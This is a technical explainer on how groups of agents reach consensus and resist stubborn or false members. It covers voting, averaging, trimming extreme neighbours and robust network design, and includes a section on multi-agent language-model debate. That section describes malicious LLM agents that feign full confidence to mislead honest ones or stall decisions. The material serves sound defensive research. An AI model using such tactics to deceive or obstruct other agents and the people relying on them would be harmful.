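| Stubborn agents for A | Support A needs to win | A's final share if it loses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0% |
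| 1% | 49.5% | 1% |
| 5% | 47.2% | 5% |
| 10% | 43.5% | 11% |
| 15% | 37.5% | 20% |
| More than 17.2% | A always wins | |

If 5% of agents are stubborn supporters of A, a 60–40 majority for B survives, but A overcomes a 52–48 majority for B. Above a threshold of about 17% stubborn supporters, A wins even if nobody else supports it at first, though this can be slow. Starting with only a stubborn 20%, A needs 15 rounds to gain a majority. If both options have the same number of stubborn supporters, the tipping point returns to 50%, but once each side has 25% of the agents, the group stays evenly split.

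These figures are for large groups. In a group of five, one stubborn agent can eventually convert the other four if agents count several messages from the same sender as separate votes. An agent that gathers three votes needs only two messages in a row from the stubborn agent to switch. Counting each sender once prevents a lone stubborn agent from doing this.

### The test with 1,000 agents

Maleszka tested how both rules react to one agent that ignores all messages. In the simulation, 1,000 agents, each with ten friends, rated up to 100 statements on a scale from −10 to 10 and exchanged messages for 1,000 time steps. Under either rule, an agent gathered 11 ratings of a statement before combining them. Maleszka measured drift, the size of the change in the group's average rating of a statement, averaged over the statements, and called a group stable if its drift was at most 0.1.

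In one configuration, drift was 0.07 under voting and 0.08 under averaging. With the stubborn agent, it rose to 1.12 and 0.89. Across all eight published configurations, drift with the stubborn agent ranged from 0.97 to 1.32 under voting and from 0.89 to 1.89 under averaging. Both rules did better than copying, where drift ranged from 2.49 to 3.15.

Neither rule was clearly more robust. Voting drifted less in six of the eight configurations, but eight tosses of a fair coin give six or more heads 14% of the time, and Maleszka published only selected configurations. Drift also doesn't measure agreement or accuracy, so a group that splits into two equal camps with opposite views can have no drift.

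The size of the rise is also puzzling. Each agent received at most about one message per time step, or roughly ten per statement over the whole run if the messages were spread evenly. That is enough for one integration, and only about one message in a thousand would come from the stubborn agent. Averaging these messages should move the mean rating by less than 0.01. The rise was nearly a hundred times as large, so something else in the simulation probably contributed.

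### How many false values each rule can withstand

When agents average their answers only once, one false value can shift the mean by any amount, but an agent has to misreport by *n* degrees to move the mean of *n* answers by one degree. Rejecting impossible values therefore limits the shift, especially in large groups. If agents accept only temperatures between −30 and 45 degrees, one false report can shift the mean of five answers by up to 15 degrees, but the mean of 100 by at most 0.75.

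The median withstands any minority of false values, but the most common value withstands them only if the honest agents' top answer has a large enough lead over the runner-up. Five false agents that all vote for the runner-up can't overturn a lead of six votes, but they can overturn a lead of four. If 20 honest agents give 20 different numbers, two false agents that send the same number will win.

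These limits assume that a faulty agent sends everyone the same value. If it sends different values to different agents, the honest ones may apply the same rule and still get different results. The classical guarantee for this case, which *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) uses as a benchmark, requires fewer than a third of the agents to be faulty.

### Dropping extreme neighbours

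To protect repeated averaging, LeBlanc and colleagues have each agent discard extreme values before it takes a mean. The builder first chooses F, the number of false agents the group should withstand. In every round, each agent does the following:

1. It sorts the values it receives from its neighbours.
2. Among the values above its own, it drops the F highest, or all of them if there are fewer than F. It does the same with the lowest values below its own.
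3. It averages the remaining values with its own.

If F is 1 and the agent at 26 is stubborn, the agents at 18 drop 26 and move to 19.75. The agents at 19 and 24 each drop 26 and one of the 18s, and move to 20.3. The four then settle at about 20.1, close to their starting mean of 19.75.

With at most F false neighbours per agent, no honest agent can leave the range of the honest starting values. But a false value within that range may pass the filter, and LeBlanc and colleagues note that an agent that never changes its value can still steer the group within the range. The group also doesn't generally reach the honest mean, and according to *Competition-Based Resilience in Distributed Quadratic Optimization* (2022), no algorithm that withstands false agents can guarantee that it will.

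The method also needs a well-connected network. Suppose eight honest agents form two groups of four, and each agent is linked to everyone in its own group and to two members of the other. If one group starts at 18, the other at 24, and F is 2, every agent discards the two values from the other group as extreme. The groups never agree, even though every agent is honest.

LeBlanc and colleagues call a network *r*-robust if, for any two separate sets of agents, at least one set has a member with *r* or more neighbours outside that set. A (2F + 1)-robust network is sufficient when each honest agent has at most F false neighbours that send everyone the same value. Checking a large network for robustness is impractical because it means examining every pair of sets, so it is easier to build a robust network from the start. To withstand F such false agents in total, a builder can link 2F + 1 agents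 to one another and then link each newcomer to at least 2F + 1 existing agents (three for one false agent, five for two).

If the network has too few links, the agents can pass on their neighbours' values as well as their own. *Resilient Consensus with Multi-hop Communication* (Yuan and Ishii, 2022) shows that this lowers the number of links required, and also covers delayed messages. Each agent can also keep giving some weight to its starting answer. In *Competition-Based Resilience in Distributed Quadratic Optimization*, this did better than dropping extremes in a sparse network with two malicious agents. If the four honest forecasters give half their weight to their starting answers, they end between 19.9 and 22.9 instead of at 26. The drawback is that they never fully agree.

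### False answers among language models

Answers in words have no highest or lowest value to drop, so in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026), each language model scores its own answer and those of its neighbours. It drops up to F of the answers that score below its own, starting with the lowest, and revises its answer using the rest.

The main comparison was with the method from *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, which relies on how confident agents say they are. That method had kept groups in agreement even when six of seven agents were malicious, but it failed when Lee and colleagues had false agents report full confidence. With this method, the majority of honest agents was right 38% to 49% of the time on 100 mathematics problems after six rounds, compared with 78% to 79% under the new filter.

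Even with the filter, discussion sometimes made answers worse. In a test on competition mathematics with four honest GPT-5.6 agents and three false ones, the honest agents were right on every problem before they talked. Afterwards they were right on 93% with the filter and 10% with the older method. A majority vote on the first answers would have scored 100%, because the four honest agents outnumbered the others. Weak honest agents benefited more, with small Qwen models improving from about 43% to between 55% and 60% on a larger set of problems.

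The filter also needs many model calls, with seven agents using 91 over six rounds. Lee and colleagues tested only one kind of false behaviour, in groups of seven and nine agents. They warn that an overconfident agent may give correct answers low scores and discard them.

Malicious agents can also prevent a group from reaching any decision. When Berdoz and colleagues added one to four malicious agents to eight honest ones that had to agree on a number, even one sharply reduced the success rate. When the group failed, it usually ran out of time and rarely settled on an invalid number. With four malicious agents, the group could reach its two-thirds threshold only if all eight honest ones voted to stop.

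### Symptoms, causes and remedies

Ties are easy to miss because programs often break them without reporting it, for example by taking the first option in a list. *Ratio-Dependent Contrarian Activation in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) describes how a bias in breaking ties can let a minority win when groups have an even number of members. If agents gather four votes and every tie goes to B, A must start with more than 77% support to win.

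| Symptom | Likely causes | Remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent camps | Too many messages stay among friends; both sides have stubborn agents; agents drop too many neighbours as extreme | Send more messages outside the circle; redraw friend lists; count the starting answers exactly |
| Frequent ties | Agents gather an even number of votes; numbers aren't rounded; identical answers have different wording | Gather an odd number; standardise the answers; break ties at random; take the median if the answers have an order |
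| A drifting mean | Messages are one-way or get lost; one agent never updates or sends too often | Compare the result with the mean of the saved answers; use pairwise gossip, or push-sum with running totals; drop extreme neighbours |
| Early unanimity | Agents read others' answers before giving their own; the agents are near copies; the discussion stops at the first sign of agreement | Record independent answers first; repeat with other message orders; check the answer against an outside source |
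| An answer nobody proposed | The mean falls between two clusters; a language model did the averaging; agents voted separately on linked statements | Check whether values between the clusters are acceptable, and if not, vote; do the arithmetic in code; vote on the evidence and infer the conclusion |
| No decision | Stubborn agents hold different values; the stopping threshold is too high | Set a time limit; look for agents that never change; fall back on a count of the starting answers |
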